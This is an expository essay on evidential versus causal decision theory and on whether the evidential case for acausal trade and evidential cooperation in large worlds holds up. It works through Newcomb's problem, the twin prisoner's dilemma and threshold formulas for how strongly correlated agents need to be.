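# The evidential case for acausal trade, and whether self-knowledge screens it off

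## Conditional expected utility and deals without contact

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it or, less formally, the one the agent would be gladdest to learn she had performed. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The two theories agree about most everyday choices. They disagree when an act is a sign of some good or bad condition but not a cause of it, and philosophers have argued over such cases since Robert Nozick first discussed one in print in 1969.

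In acausal trade, if it is possible at all, two parties who can never make contact each do something that benefits the other, because each thinks her own choice bears on what the other does. CDT gives a self-interested party no reason to keep her side of such a deal, but EDT may, because keeping it is evidence that a similar party keeps his.

### Evidence and influence

The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. It measures how likely S is supposing A is true, and its definition does not involve causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, where the two biases are equally likely. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss lands heads is 0.5. Given heads on the first toss, it is 0.82, because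 heads suggests that the coin favours heads. The first toss does not influence the second, but each is evidence about the other because the coin's bias is a common cause of both.

Richard Jeffrey built EDT on conditional probability in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and restated the idea in a later chapter, *Decision*. He treats an act as a proposition that the agent makes true, and the value of an act as the utility she should expect given that the proposition is true:

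V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and u(A & S) is the utility of performing A when S is true. Jeffrey applies the same measure to things nobody chooses, such as whether tomorrow is sunny or rainy. V ranks the two by how welcome the news of each would be, which is why philosophers often call V an act's news value.

The causal formula differs in one place:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A & S)

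Here the states must be ones that the act cannot influence, and each state gets the same probability whichever act is being evaluated. This restriction is needed to avoid a well-known mistake, in which a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns the student utilities of 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without study. Her probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. V is then 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so EDT recommends studying.

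CDT reaches the same answer by describing the states differently. It can't use "pass" and "fail" as states, because studying affects which one occurs. In 1981, David Lewis proposed using what he called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. Three are enough for the student: she would pass regardless (probability 0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), or she would fail regardless (0.1). Weighting her utilities by these probabilities gives 0.1 and −0.6 again. The theories agree because the link between studying and passing is entirely causal.

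Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the contrast in terms of modern statistics. Comparing how well off smokers and non-smokers are on average measures an association, while comparing how well off people would be if everybody smoked and if nobody did measures a causal effect. An EDT agent chooses the option with the highest estimated value of the first kind, and a CDT agent chooses the option with the highest estimated value of the second.

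### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's 1969 case came from the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already examined her and guessed what she will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

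Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case through for a predictor who is right nine times in ten, with utility equal to dollars:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a wide margin.

For CDT the relevant states are "the million is there" and "the box is empty". Nothing the agent does now can change which state obtains, so CDT uses the same probability p that the million is there for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever p is. Two-boxing is said to *dominate* because it is better in every state and the states do not depend on the act. The CDT agent can trust the predictor's record and accept that one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million, yet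 still deny that this is a reason to one-box.

Each side has an argument that many people find decisive when they first hear it. One-boxers point out that they almost always leave with a million dollars while two-boxers almost always leave with a thousand, and the only stated goal was money. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers were offered more. People who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. Two-boxers add a thought experiment that goes back to Nozick, in which the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice before she hears it.

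*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) attributes fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus to how abstractly people have posed the problem. Neal describes predictors that could operate with present-day statistics and argues that one should take both boxes against them. Neal makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which in Neal's view would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and Neal concludes that CDT itself would recommend taking one box. Sjölander attributes the lack of consensus to the lack of an agreed measure of how well a decision theory performs, so that writers on each side claim their theory gets the case right without saying by what standard.

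### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

A version of the prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue without a predictor, which makes the issue harder to dismiss as a curiosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which also goes back to Nozick's paper, the players know that they are copies of each other or reason very similarly. A player who cooperates then has strong evidence that her twin cooperates too.

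Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two problems are the same. He first gives the dilemma Newcomb's payoffs. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Nothing a prisoner does can affect whether she gets the million herself. In Newcomb's problem, she is also offered a thousand and can't affect whether she gets the million, but the million depends on a prediction that she will leave the thousand, rather than on a partner leaving his.

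Lewis removes the remaining difference by dropping the inessential features of the prediction. It need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to form a belief about what the agent will do, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* support a prediction. The best such process would be to make a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. But replicas can be imperfect, and the most readily available one is another person facing the same choice, as the other prisoner is.

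The argument extends from a replica to a fellow prisoner only if a rough likeness is enough, and with these payoffs it is. Let a be the probability the agent assigns to the process predicting correctly given that she takes the thousand, and b the same probability given that she declines. Declining has an expected value of 1,000,000b, and taking has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000. Declining has the higher expected value when a + b is greater than 1.001, or when the average of the two exceeds 0.5005. A partner whose choice predicts the agent's own barely better than a coin flip is therefore enough for EDT to recommend declining while CDT recommends taking.

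The figure is low largely because the stakes are so lopsided, but less extreme payoffs can produce the same conflict. In the textbook chapter's example, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. If a prisoner is 80 percent confident that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

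Lewis did not think any of this supported cooperation. He took both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would have taken the thousand in the dilemma, however alike the prisoners were and however certain they were of deciding alike, because in his view neither prisoner's own choice affected whether he got the million. He argued only that someone who one-boxes because one-boxers probably get their millions has the same reason to cooperate with a like-minded partner. Neal partly resists equating the two problems and classes the prisoner's dilemma with an "impersonal" relative of Newcomb's problem, but also recommends defecting. Lewis's argument is useful for the evidential case because it shows that the conflict requires no predictor, only two separate agents whose choices are correlated.

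### Acausal trade and the 1-for-3 deal

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, defines acausal trade as two agents reaching a deal although they cannot interact causally. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *acausal trade* traces the idea to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and describes traders who cannot communicate or rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They may have no direct evidence that the other party exists, so each might have to infer from general considerations that someone probably wants a certain thing and is probably reasoning about them in the same way.

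Sources differ on what connects the traders. In the Forum entry, each party can predict the other well, and the two need not be similar. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) likewise associates "acausal trade" with agents who simulate one another. The paper itself is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that people should benefit the values of distant agents who resemble them, because doing so is evidence that those agents do the same for them. It begins with two artificial agents with identical source code in a prisoner's dilemma, then suggests that humans may be similarly related to inhabitants of unreachably distant parts of the universe. Since those inhabitants may want different things than humans do, both sides could gain from an exchange. The evidential argument applies both to agents who simulate each other and to agents who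 only resemble each other, because it needs only a correlation between their choices.

Armstrong's introductory post *Acausal trade* describes agents in separate rooms who will never meet, each of whom can lower her own utility to raise that of someone in another room. In a two-person version, an agent and her partner can each give up 1 unit of utility to give the other 3. Each knows the terms and cares only about her own total. They choose only once, and neither will ever find out what the other did. Giving up the unit is called *compliance* with the deal.

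| | Partner pays | Partner does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | 2 each | agent −1, partner 3 |
| **Agent does not pay** | agent 3, partner −1 | 0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping one's unit dominates. If the partner gives up his unit, the agent gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by giving it up. If he keeps his, she gets 0 by keeping hers and −1 by giving it up.

Let q be the agent's probability that her partner exists and pays. Under CDT, paying is worth 3q − 1 to her and not paying is worth 3q. Paying is therefore worth 1 unit less whatever q is, so she declines even if she is certain he will pay. Two CDT agents end with nothing, whereas two agents who paid would have had 2 each. A defender of CDT can accept this, since neither agent could have made herself better off by acting differently.

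Where CDT uses a single probability q that the partner pays, EDT uses two: the probability that he pays given that the agent pays, and the probability that he pays given that she does not. If the first is sufficiently larger than the second, she should comply. Because the agent and her partner have no contact, the difference has to come from something that influences both choices, such as a shared way of reasoning or similar motives, much as the coin's bias affects both tosses.

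But someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second toss from the first, and an agent deciding whether to pay often knows a lot about her own motives. Newcomb's problem rules out this difficulty by stipulation. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine case is that nothing the participant knows while deliberating, including a felt inclination toward one box, should change her probability that the prediction is correct given her choice. Nothing guarantees this in a deal between strangers, so it is unclear whether the agent's paying is still evidence about her partner once she knows why she is inclined to pay.

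## The evidential argument for keeping an acausal deal

Suppose for now that the agent's choice does carry information about her partner's. The case for paying in the 1-for-3 deal then has four premises:

1. A partner exists who is out of contact and faces the same kind of choice.
2. Each party can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and b is larger than c.
3. The agent's compliance makes it more probable that her partner complies. The size of the increase is d, the probability that he complies given that she does, minus the probability that he complies given that she does not.
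4. An agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it.

These premises do not quite establish that she should comply, because d could be positive but too small to make up for what she loses by complying.

### How large d has to be

Write p₁ and p₀ for the two probabilities in the third premise, so that d = p₁ − p₀. Then:

V(comply) = p₁b − c

V(refuse) = p₀b

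V(comply) − V(refuse) = (p₁ − p₀)b − c = db − c

EDT therefore recommends complying if and only if d exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 in the 1-for-3 deal. If p₁ is 0.82 and p₀ is 0.18, then d is 0.64, complying is worth 0.82 × 3 − 1 = 1.46, and refusing is worth 0.18 × 3 = 0.54.

Under EDT, the partner's overall likelihood of complying makes no difference to whether the agent should pay. Suppose he is 99 percent likely to pay if she pays and 70 percent likely if she does not. He will probably pay either way, but d is only 0.29, so her expected payoff is higher if she keeps her unit (2.10 against 1.97). If the figures are 40 percent and 2 percent, he will probably not pay, but d is 0.38 and she should pay (0.20 against 0.06). Her reason for paying therefore differs from that of someone who keeps a deal because the other party is reliable.

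Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, derives the same threshold and applies it to two parties who are each 80 percent likely to do whatever the other does. In this case, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than five thirds of what each party gives up.

However, saying that two agents are "80 percent similar" does not determine d. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language models played games of this kind and were told how similar the other player was. In one response at 80 percent similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 assumed an 80 percent chance that the other player would reach the same conclusion, valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, and cooperated. Those values fit a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and a d of 0.6. On the same reading, 60 percent similarity would make d only 0.2, and defecting would be better. But a model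 that cooperated at 60 percent similarity in effect used 0.6 as d. Claude Haiku 4.5 also defected in other responses at 80 percent similarity, reasoning that defecting dominates.

### Twenty players

Oesterheld's main example is a donation game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. In 1983, Hofstadter introduced the term "superrationality" for cooperating because similar reasoners can be expected to make the same choice. In the game, twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. The letter says that the players think about odd decision problems in similar ways, and each cares only about her own bank balance.

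If everyone answers C, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone answers D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other nineteen do, D pays $5 more than C, so CDT recommends D.

Suppose a player's answering C is evidence that raises the probability of each other player answering C by d. She then expects 19 × 2 × d = 38d more dollars from them and gives up 5. EDT therefore favors C when d exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13, which means that her answer must be evidence for more than 2.5 additional expected cooperators among the other nineteen.

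With only two players and the same amounts, C would be a mistake even for perfect copies, since each would pay $5 and receive only $2. Cooperating is worthwhile in the larger game because each person's C helps nineteen others at once. In a group, then, the total an agent would receive if everyone complied has to exceed her cost, but the benefit from any one partner can be smaller than that cost.

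### Many partners in a large world

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning seldom matters among people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. ECL applies the reasoning to agents too far apart to reach each other, who can still help or hinder one another's goals if they care about what happens far away.

In one of the paper's examples, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it further and gain 1 unit by her own standards, or create something worth 100 units to agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. Both would gain if each served the other's values. "Deal" is a loose word for this, because nobody makes an offer. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*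 (2024) also points out that parties to a classic acausal trade usually want to verify that the other is cooperating, while participants in ECL do not.

Most distant agents presumably resemble any given agent only slightly. Oesterheld's answer is that there are a great many of them. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percent more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators. With many partners the condition for complying becomes

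Σ dᵢbᵢ > c

where dᵢ is the value of d for partner i and bᵢ is what she receives if that partner complies. If a thousand partners would each give her 3 units, a cost of 1 is worth paying once d exceeds 1/3,000.

Oesterheld argues that this is not a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize if the other agents decide mostly independently of one another. Someone who draws many balls from a box in which one in a thousand is blue will almost certainly draw some blue ones, and a 1 percent shift across a billion nearly independent agents is similarly dependable. The expected value would be the same if there were a 1 percent chance that all billion moved in step with her and a 99 percent chance that none did, but that would be a long shot, so Oesterheld's reply depends on the assumption of independence.

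A more serious difficulty is that large numbers of partners may not help at all. Oesterheld's own example calculation shows why. There are n agents with unrelated goals, and their choices are perfectly correlated. Each can either produce an amount b_u for her own values or produce b_other for each of k members of the group picked at random. If everyone helps others, any particular act of help benefits a given agent with probability k/n. She therefore expects

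n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other

and helping is better if and only if k × b_other exceeds b_u. The size of the group has cancelled out. A bigger group contains more givers, but it also contains more recipients.

If the correlation is imperfect and the same for everyone, the left side is multiplied by d (ignoring a term that is negligible when n is large). If each agent can help only one other, giving up 1 unit to provide 3, d must exceed 1/3 however many partners there are. A small d is enough only if each act of help reaches many agents, as in the donation game, where k is 19. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes goods that might meet this condition. Many people want these goods to exist for moral reasons, as with less poverty in distant countries, so one contribution can further what all of them want. Forethought tentatively takes the gains from funding such goods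 jointly as a reason to encourage ECL.

There are also the agents who share the agent's values. If she cares about what happens everywhere, her complying is bad news in one respect, because it suggests that like-minded agents elsewhere are also giving up resources that would have served those values. Suppose Nₛ others share her values, with correlation dₛ, and Nₒ others have different values, with correlation dₒ. Complying is then better when

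Nₒ × dₒ × b > (1 + Nₛ × dₛ) × c

Suppose there are a million agents of each kind, the terms are 1-for-3, dₛ is 0.01 and dₒ is 0.001. Her complying is then evidence that her values gain 3,000 units from agents with other values and lose about 10,000 through agents who share hers. She should refuse, although complying looked like a very good deal when the 3,000 was compared only with the 1 unit she gives up herself. With numbers this large, her decision depends almost entirely on the ratio of dₒ to dₛ, so making every correlation ten times weaker or stronger has almost no effect on it.

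DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. DiGiovanni is therefore sceptical that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems. Oesterheld considered a simpler version of this worry, that people might be correlated only with near-copies of themselves, and replied that a decision theory can serve any goals, so agents with very different values may still reason alike. That reply makes it likely that dₒ is above zero, but it does not show that dₒ is more than a third as large as dₛ, which the figures above require. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently count ECL among its research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

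### Gains from trade under uncertainty

An agent in a large world does not know who else is in it. Treutlein models this with n players, one for each causally separate region. Every player has a type, which consists of its values and what it is able to do for each set of values. A player of type t knows its own type and assigns a probability p(t′ | t) to any other player's being of type t′. The model assumes that the value of what happens in different regions simply adds up, which excludes, for example, someone who cares about average well-being across the whole universe. It also assumes a finite number of players who start from the same prior probabilities. The expected utility for type t of a plan that assigns an action to every type is then

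EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ contributes to the values of type t, and the sum runs over all types, including t.

When n is large, the first term hardly matters. A compromise then benefits players of type t if they gain more from other types' changed behaviour than they lose from their own type's, with each type's effect weighted by its probability. A player who is certain that everyone else shares her values has nothing to gain from compromise.

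Treutlein illustrates the effect of the number of players with an example that has two equally probable types and two actions. The cooperative action contributes 2 to the values of each type, while the selfish action contributes 3 to the player's own type and nothing to the other. Suppose that players of the two types are perfectly correlated. With one other player, cooperating is worth 4 and acting selfishly is worth 4.5. Cooperating is worse despite the perfect correlation because there is an even chance that the other player has the same values, which would leave nothing to trade. With ten other players, cooperating is better, at 22 to 18. With m other players, cooperating is worth 2 + 2m and acting selfishly is worth 3 + 1.5m, so cooperating is better when m is at least three.

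How much a deal is worth also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein considers two types who can divide resources between their own values and each other's, and who settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would have had without a deal. Let p be the probability that another player shares the agent's type. If utility is the square root of resources, the gain relative to having no deal is √(1 − 2p(1 − p))/p − 1. Treutlein gives a corresponding formula for logarithmic returns. Evaluating both produces these gains:

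| Probability that another player shares the agent's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 9% |

The square-root column falls so steeply because an agent who thinks the other type is rare both gives it less and expects less from it. Armstrong had earlier called this pattern a "double decrease". An agent who thinks most of her counterparts share her values may therefore pass the test for a worthwhile deal but have very little to gain.

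Treutlein also uses the model to work out which beliefs about everyone's choices are consistent. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing her action while the others' actions stay fixed. In this model, everyone then serves her own values. Treutlein instead adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which any action that a player might take has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Treutlein proves that any plan that is at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So agents can coherently believe that they will all cooperate and that each is right to do so.

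The selfish Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, and the mathematics does not determine which of the two sets of beliefs an agent ought to have. If the players' actions are independent, only the selfish outcome remains. Treutlein explicitly leaves aside where dependencies between agents come from, so the model shows what follows from the third premise but does not support the premise itself.

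Compliance is also harder to define here than in the 1-for-3 deal, where there is only one way to comply. Treutlein shows that to reach an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing, agents must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. They have to choose the weights without communicating. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a possible focal point, but finds that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among its members. An agent's compliance with one compromise may therefore be evidence that others comply with a different one, which benefits her less.

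### Deals in a circle

In an acausal deal, an agent can help one party and be helped by another. In Oesterheld's donation circle, six people each choose between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next person round, so nobody can repay the person who gives to her. Let d be how much more likely the person before her is to give if she gives than if she keeps the money. If her giving is evidence that the person before her gives, she should give whenever d exceeds 2/5, as she would in a two-way exchange.

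The deal breaks down more easily in a line of people than in a circle. If the participants know their positions, nobody can give the first anything, so she keeps her $2. The second can foresee this and keeps hers, and by the same reasoning, so does everyone after her. If the line is long and nobody knows her position, each participant probably has someone before her, so the argument for giving applies again.

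Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, considers a case where the evidence runs in a circle. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, and may do so for both. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with d equal to 0.5. In the opposite direction, d is zero. This asymmetry could arise if each of them had already learned a lot about what one neighbour did, because their own choice would then give them little further evidence about that neighbour.

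EDT recommends that Alice send $3 to Carol, who can take her own choice as evidence about Alice's, even though Alice's choice is no evidence about Carol's. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, and the corresponding act for Bob is to send $3 to Alice, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If Alice sent the money to Bob instead, the corresponding act for Bob would be to send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. By the same reasoning, Bob pays Alice and Carol pays Bob. According to Finnveden, the pattern needs either a closed circle or an endless line, since otherwise somebody has no reason to pay, which in turn removes the others' reasons to pay.

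The example shows that d in the threshold formula must concern the agent's potential benefactor, who may not be her beneficiary. This distinction also affects what she should want to find out. Finnveden supposes that each link in the circle is equally likely to be complete (d = 1) or absent (d = 0), and that an agent can pay 10 cents to learn which is true of one link. Each agent commits in advance to a rule for using the information.

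Suppose Alice pays Carol only if she learns that her own choice is evidence about Bob's. Bob's matching rule is to pay Alice only if his choice is evidence about Carol's. This halves Alice's expected payment to $0.50, but it also halves her expected receipts from $1.50 to $0.75, leaving her with $0.15 after the 10 cents. She does much better if she instead checks whether *Carol's* choice is evidence about Alice's. Bob's matching rule is then to pay Alice if her choice is evidence about his, and in exactly those cases her adopting the rule is evidence that he has adopted it. She still expects to receive $1.50, pays $0.50 on average plus the 10 cents, and comes out $0.90 ahead.

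### Whether suitable partners exist

When a deal has only one hypothetical partner, doubt about whether he exists weakens the case for complying. If he exists with probability e, and the agent's choice is no evidence about whether he exists, then d is e times the value it would have if he certainly existed. If that value is 0.64, the 1-for-3 deal is worth keeping only if e is above 0.52. It would be hard to be that confident that a specific stranger one has only imagined exists.

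A suitable partner is far more likely to exist somewhere if the universe is large enough, and Oesterheld relies on physical theories that imply such a universe. Oesterheld also lists further conditions for taking part. A distant agent must care about the state of the world, not only about her own mind or conduct, and her concern must extend to regions where other cooperators live. Those cooperators must be able to work out what she values and have the power to promote it, and the exchange must leave everyone better off. Someone who cares only about her own bank balance can play Hofstadter's game, where an organiser pays out the money, but she can't be a partner across unreachable distances because nobody can send her anything.

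Oesterheld supposes that perhaps 99.99 percent of agents are not correlated with us on this question, and says that inadvertently benefiting these free riders does not matter. That seems right if correlated agents can direct their help to one another's values. If recipients were instead drawn at random from the whole population, only one act of help in 10,000 would reach a correlated agent, and the benefit would have to be 10,000 times larger to justify the same sacrifice. Oesterheld does recommend excluding agents who never cooperate in this way, since every cooperator can adopt that rule without fearing that others will use it to exclude her. Applying the rule requires some idea of who those agents are and what they value.

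If the universe is infinite, the totals that EDT compares may be infinite for both acts, making their difference undefined. Treutlein expects that a solution to this general problem in ethics would not change the conclusions. He worries more that there may be a continuum of agents with a continuum of values, which the finite model might not approximate well.

### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost

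The least surprising premise is that a recipient can gain more from help than the giver loses by giving it. Ordinary trade depends on the same fact. Because returns diminish, an agent who has largely satisfied her own values locally can often do more for someone else's values than for her own. Regions may also differ in what they are good at producing. In *Universes can specialize*, Stein-Perlman (2026) proposes that each universe produce the goods in which it has the greatest comparative advantage.

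It is doubtful whether agents who have never met know enough to help each other. If a partner's attempt to help does the agent any good only with probability g, the expected benefit falls to gb and the threshold rises to c/(gb). When g is one half, the 1-for-3 deal requires d to exceed 2/3. Oesterheld argues that evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution support educated guesses about what distant agents value, and that people on Earth help each other without a complete account of anyone's values. This is plausible for broad aims such as reducing suffering, but less so for values that depend on many details, where an attempt that gets a few of them wrong may do the recipient little good.

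### Whether to maximize conditional expected utility

CDT rejects the remaining premise, and therefore the conclusion, however strong the correlation is. CDT has considerable support among philosophers. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30 percent favoured two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favoured one-boxing. Specialists in decision theory in the survey were especially inclined to favour two-boxing.

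Someone who rejects EDT may still have reason to cooperate, because several other decision theories also recommend cooperating with sufficiently similar agents. Oesterheld therefore stays neutral among these theories. Even CDT recommends committing to cooperate in one situation. Suppose an agent learns today that someone will copy her tonight and that she will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. If she can bind herself today to cooperate, she has an ordinary causal reason to do so, since the copies will inherit the commitment. But her commitment has no effect on a partner who already exists and whose choice doesn't causally depend on her, so CDT still recommends refusing to cooperate with him.

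An agent who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right can weight the expected utility under each theory by her confidence in it. If her confidence is w in EDT and 1 − w in CDT, complying scores w(db − c) + (1 − w)(−c) = wdb − c. In the 1-for-3 deal with d at 0.64, she should comply if w is above 0.52. Where many partners could each benefit many agents, wdb may be large enough to exceed c even if w is small, and Treutlein notes that there may be a wager of this kind in favour of taking ECL into account. The method assumes that a unit of expected utility counts equally under EDT and CDT, which neither theory implies.

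The effects of these doubts multiply. Suppose an agent would assign d a value of 0.64 if she were sure her partner existed. If she is only 90 percent sure that he exists, and 80 percent sure that his help would do her any good, she must be more than 72 percent confident in EDT for the 1-for-3 deal to be worth keeping.

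## How strongly one agent's choice indicates another's

Every calculation so far has assumed a value for d. The actual value depends on how similar the two agents are in whatever determines their choices, and on how much the agent already knows about her partner. If she has already seen what he chose, her own choice gives her no further evidence about his, even if the two are exactly alike.

### Copies and near copies

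Two agents are most closely correlated when they are exact copies, receive exactly the same information and decide deterministically, like two runs of one computer program on the same input. Oesterheld points out that no possible world contains two such copies who decide differently. In the 1-for-3 deal, the agent's copy is therefore certain to choose as she does, so d is 1. Refusing still dominates, but the two outcomes in which only one of them pays cannot occur.

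The correlation survives a fair amount of noise. Suppose two near copies share a way of reasoning that favours either paying or refusing, and the agent has no idea which. Each follows it with probability 1 − s and slips into the opposite act with probability s, independently of the other. Then

p₁ = (1 − s)² + s²

d = (1 − 2s)²

If each copy slips one time in ten, p₁ is 0.82 and d is 0.64, the figures used earlier for the 1-for-3 deal. The agent should take that deal as long as the slip rate s is below about 0.21.

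Oesterheld's near copies differ in ways that don't affect the decision. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and their letters from Hofstadter are in different typefaces. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, doubts that real differences matter so little. A person's response to an argument may depend on her mood, or on the voice and status of whoever presents it, so the same woman on two different days might not be correlated with herself. In the formula, this means that s is often close to one half, where d is zero. That is plausible for a long chain of judgments about what distant strangers value, but less so for a choice between paying one unit and keeping it, which someone who has thought about the matter would probably make the same way on both days.

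### Similar reasoning and different values

Partners with identical values have nothing to trade, so an acausal deal needs agents who reason alike but want different things. Oesterheld holds that such agents' choices are correlated through their reasons. Suppose Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. An observer who later sees Bob injure his left arm will expect him to bandage it with his right hand, not to start bandaging Anna. The observer can tell which features of Anna's behaviour carry over to Bob because she understands that Anna was trying to stop the bleeding.

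Acting for a particular reason is therefore no evidence about agents who do not know or care about that reason. A player who cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing from her choice about nineteen others who she knows make fun of superrationality. The same principle prevents a player from exploiting the correlation. Dennis might like everyone to adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but he favours it only because it benefits him, and the corresponding reason would lead a player called Dana to favour a rule that exempts Dana.

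When the agents' situations differ, it is harder to say which choice by one corresponds to which choice by another. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players who reason alike own some cake and can send each other pieces. The first has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. All three would gain if the first ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. If the first player sends her strawberry cake to the second, it is unclear how much vanilla that choice indicates she will receive.

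In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for the correspondence at a more abstract level, counting "think this thought" or "decide by this procedure" as actions. Deciding to give more weight to the values of agents one is plausibly correlated with has an obvious counterpart for an agent in very different circumstances, whereas sending a strawberry cake may have none. In the discussion of the FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a defender of ECL relies on a single general commitment to do one's best from now on for the combined values of everyone taking part. The defender is optimistic that such a commitment is possible, that it would occur to many different agents, and that they would all be in roughly the same position when deciding whether to make it. Another participant replied that the argument depends heavily on this assumption. The commitment may correlate agents well on whether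 to cooperate, but they would still have to work out separately what cooperating involves, and their answers could differ.

Nobody has a precise general theory of when such decisions correlate. Oesterheld doesn't expect a simple one, and compares the problem to identifying the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics. Buhler attempted one in *Conditions for superrationality-motivated cooperation* (2022) and arrived at two requirements: significant credence that the decisions are linked, and significant credence in superrationality. A commenter objected to the word "significant", which leaves open how much credence is enough.

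Buhler's later essay argues that sharing a decision theory is far from enough to make two agents' decisions correlate. The agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have received compatible evidence, and Buhler thinks agents of unrelated origin will rarely meet all these conditions. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because of common ancestry rather than convergent evolution. If correlated decisions likewise come mostly from shared genes, experiences or design, the same background will have shaped the agents' values too, so correlated agents will tend to want the same things. Buhler now thinks DiGiovanni has made the case better.

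This is a serious problem for ECL because, as the earlier figures showed, the verdict can depend on the ratio of an agent's correlation with those who have other values to her correlation with those who share hers. Buhler's analogy is weaker where a problem has a single correct solution. Anyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39, whatever her ancestry. If whether to cooperate were that kind of problem, competent agents would reach the same answer even if they had nothing else in common.

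### Common rationality and Hofstadter's experiment

In Hofstadter's division example, schoolchildren work out the answer to a sum rather than choosing it, and he thought rational players should treat his letter in the same way. Each player knows that all of them are rational and have the same information, so they must all reach the same answer. Since everyone does better if that answer is C, she should answer C. Oesterheld treats this as a case of perfect correlation but prefers to argue from similar ways of thinking, because people outside a thought experiment have no organiser to assure them that everyone is rational.

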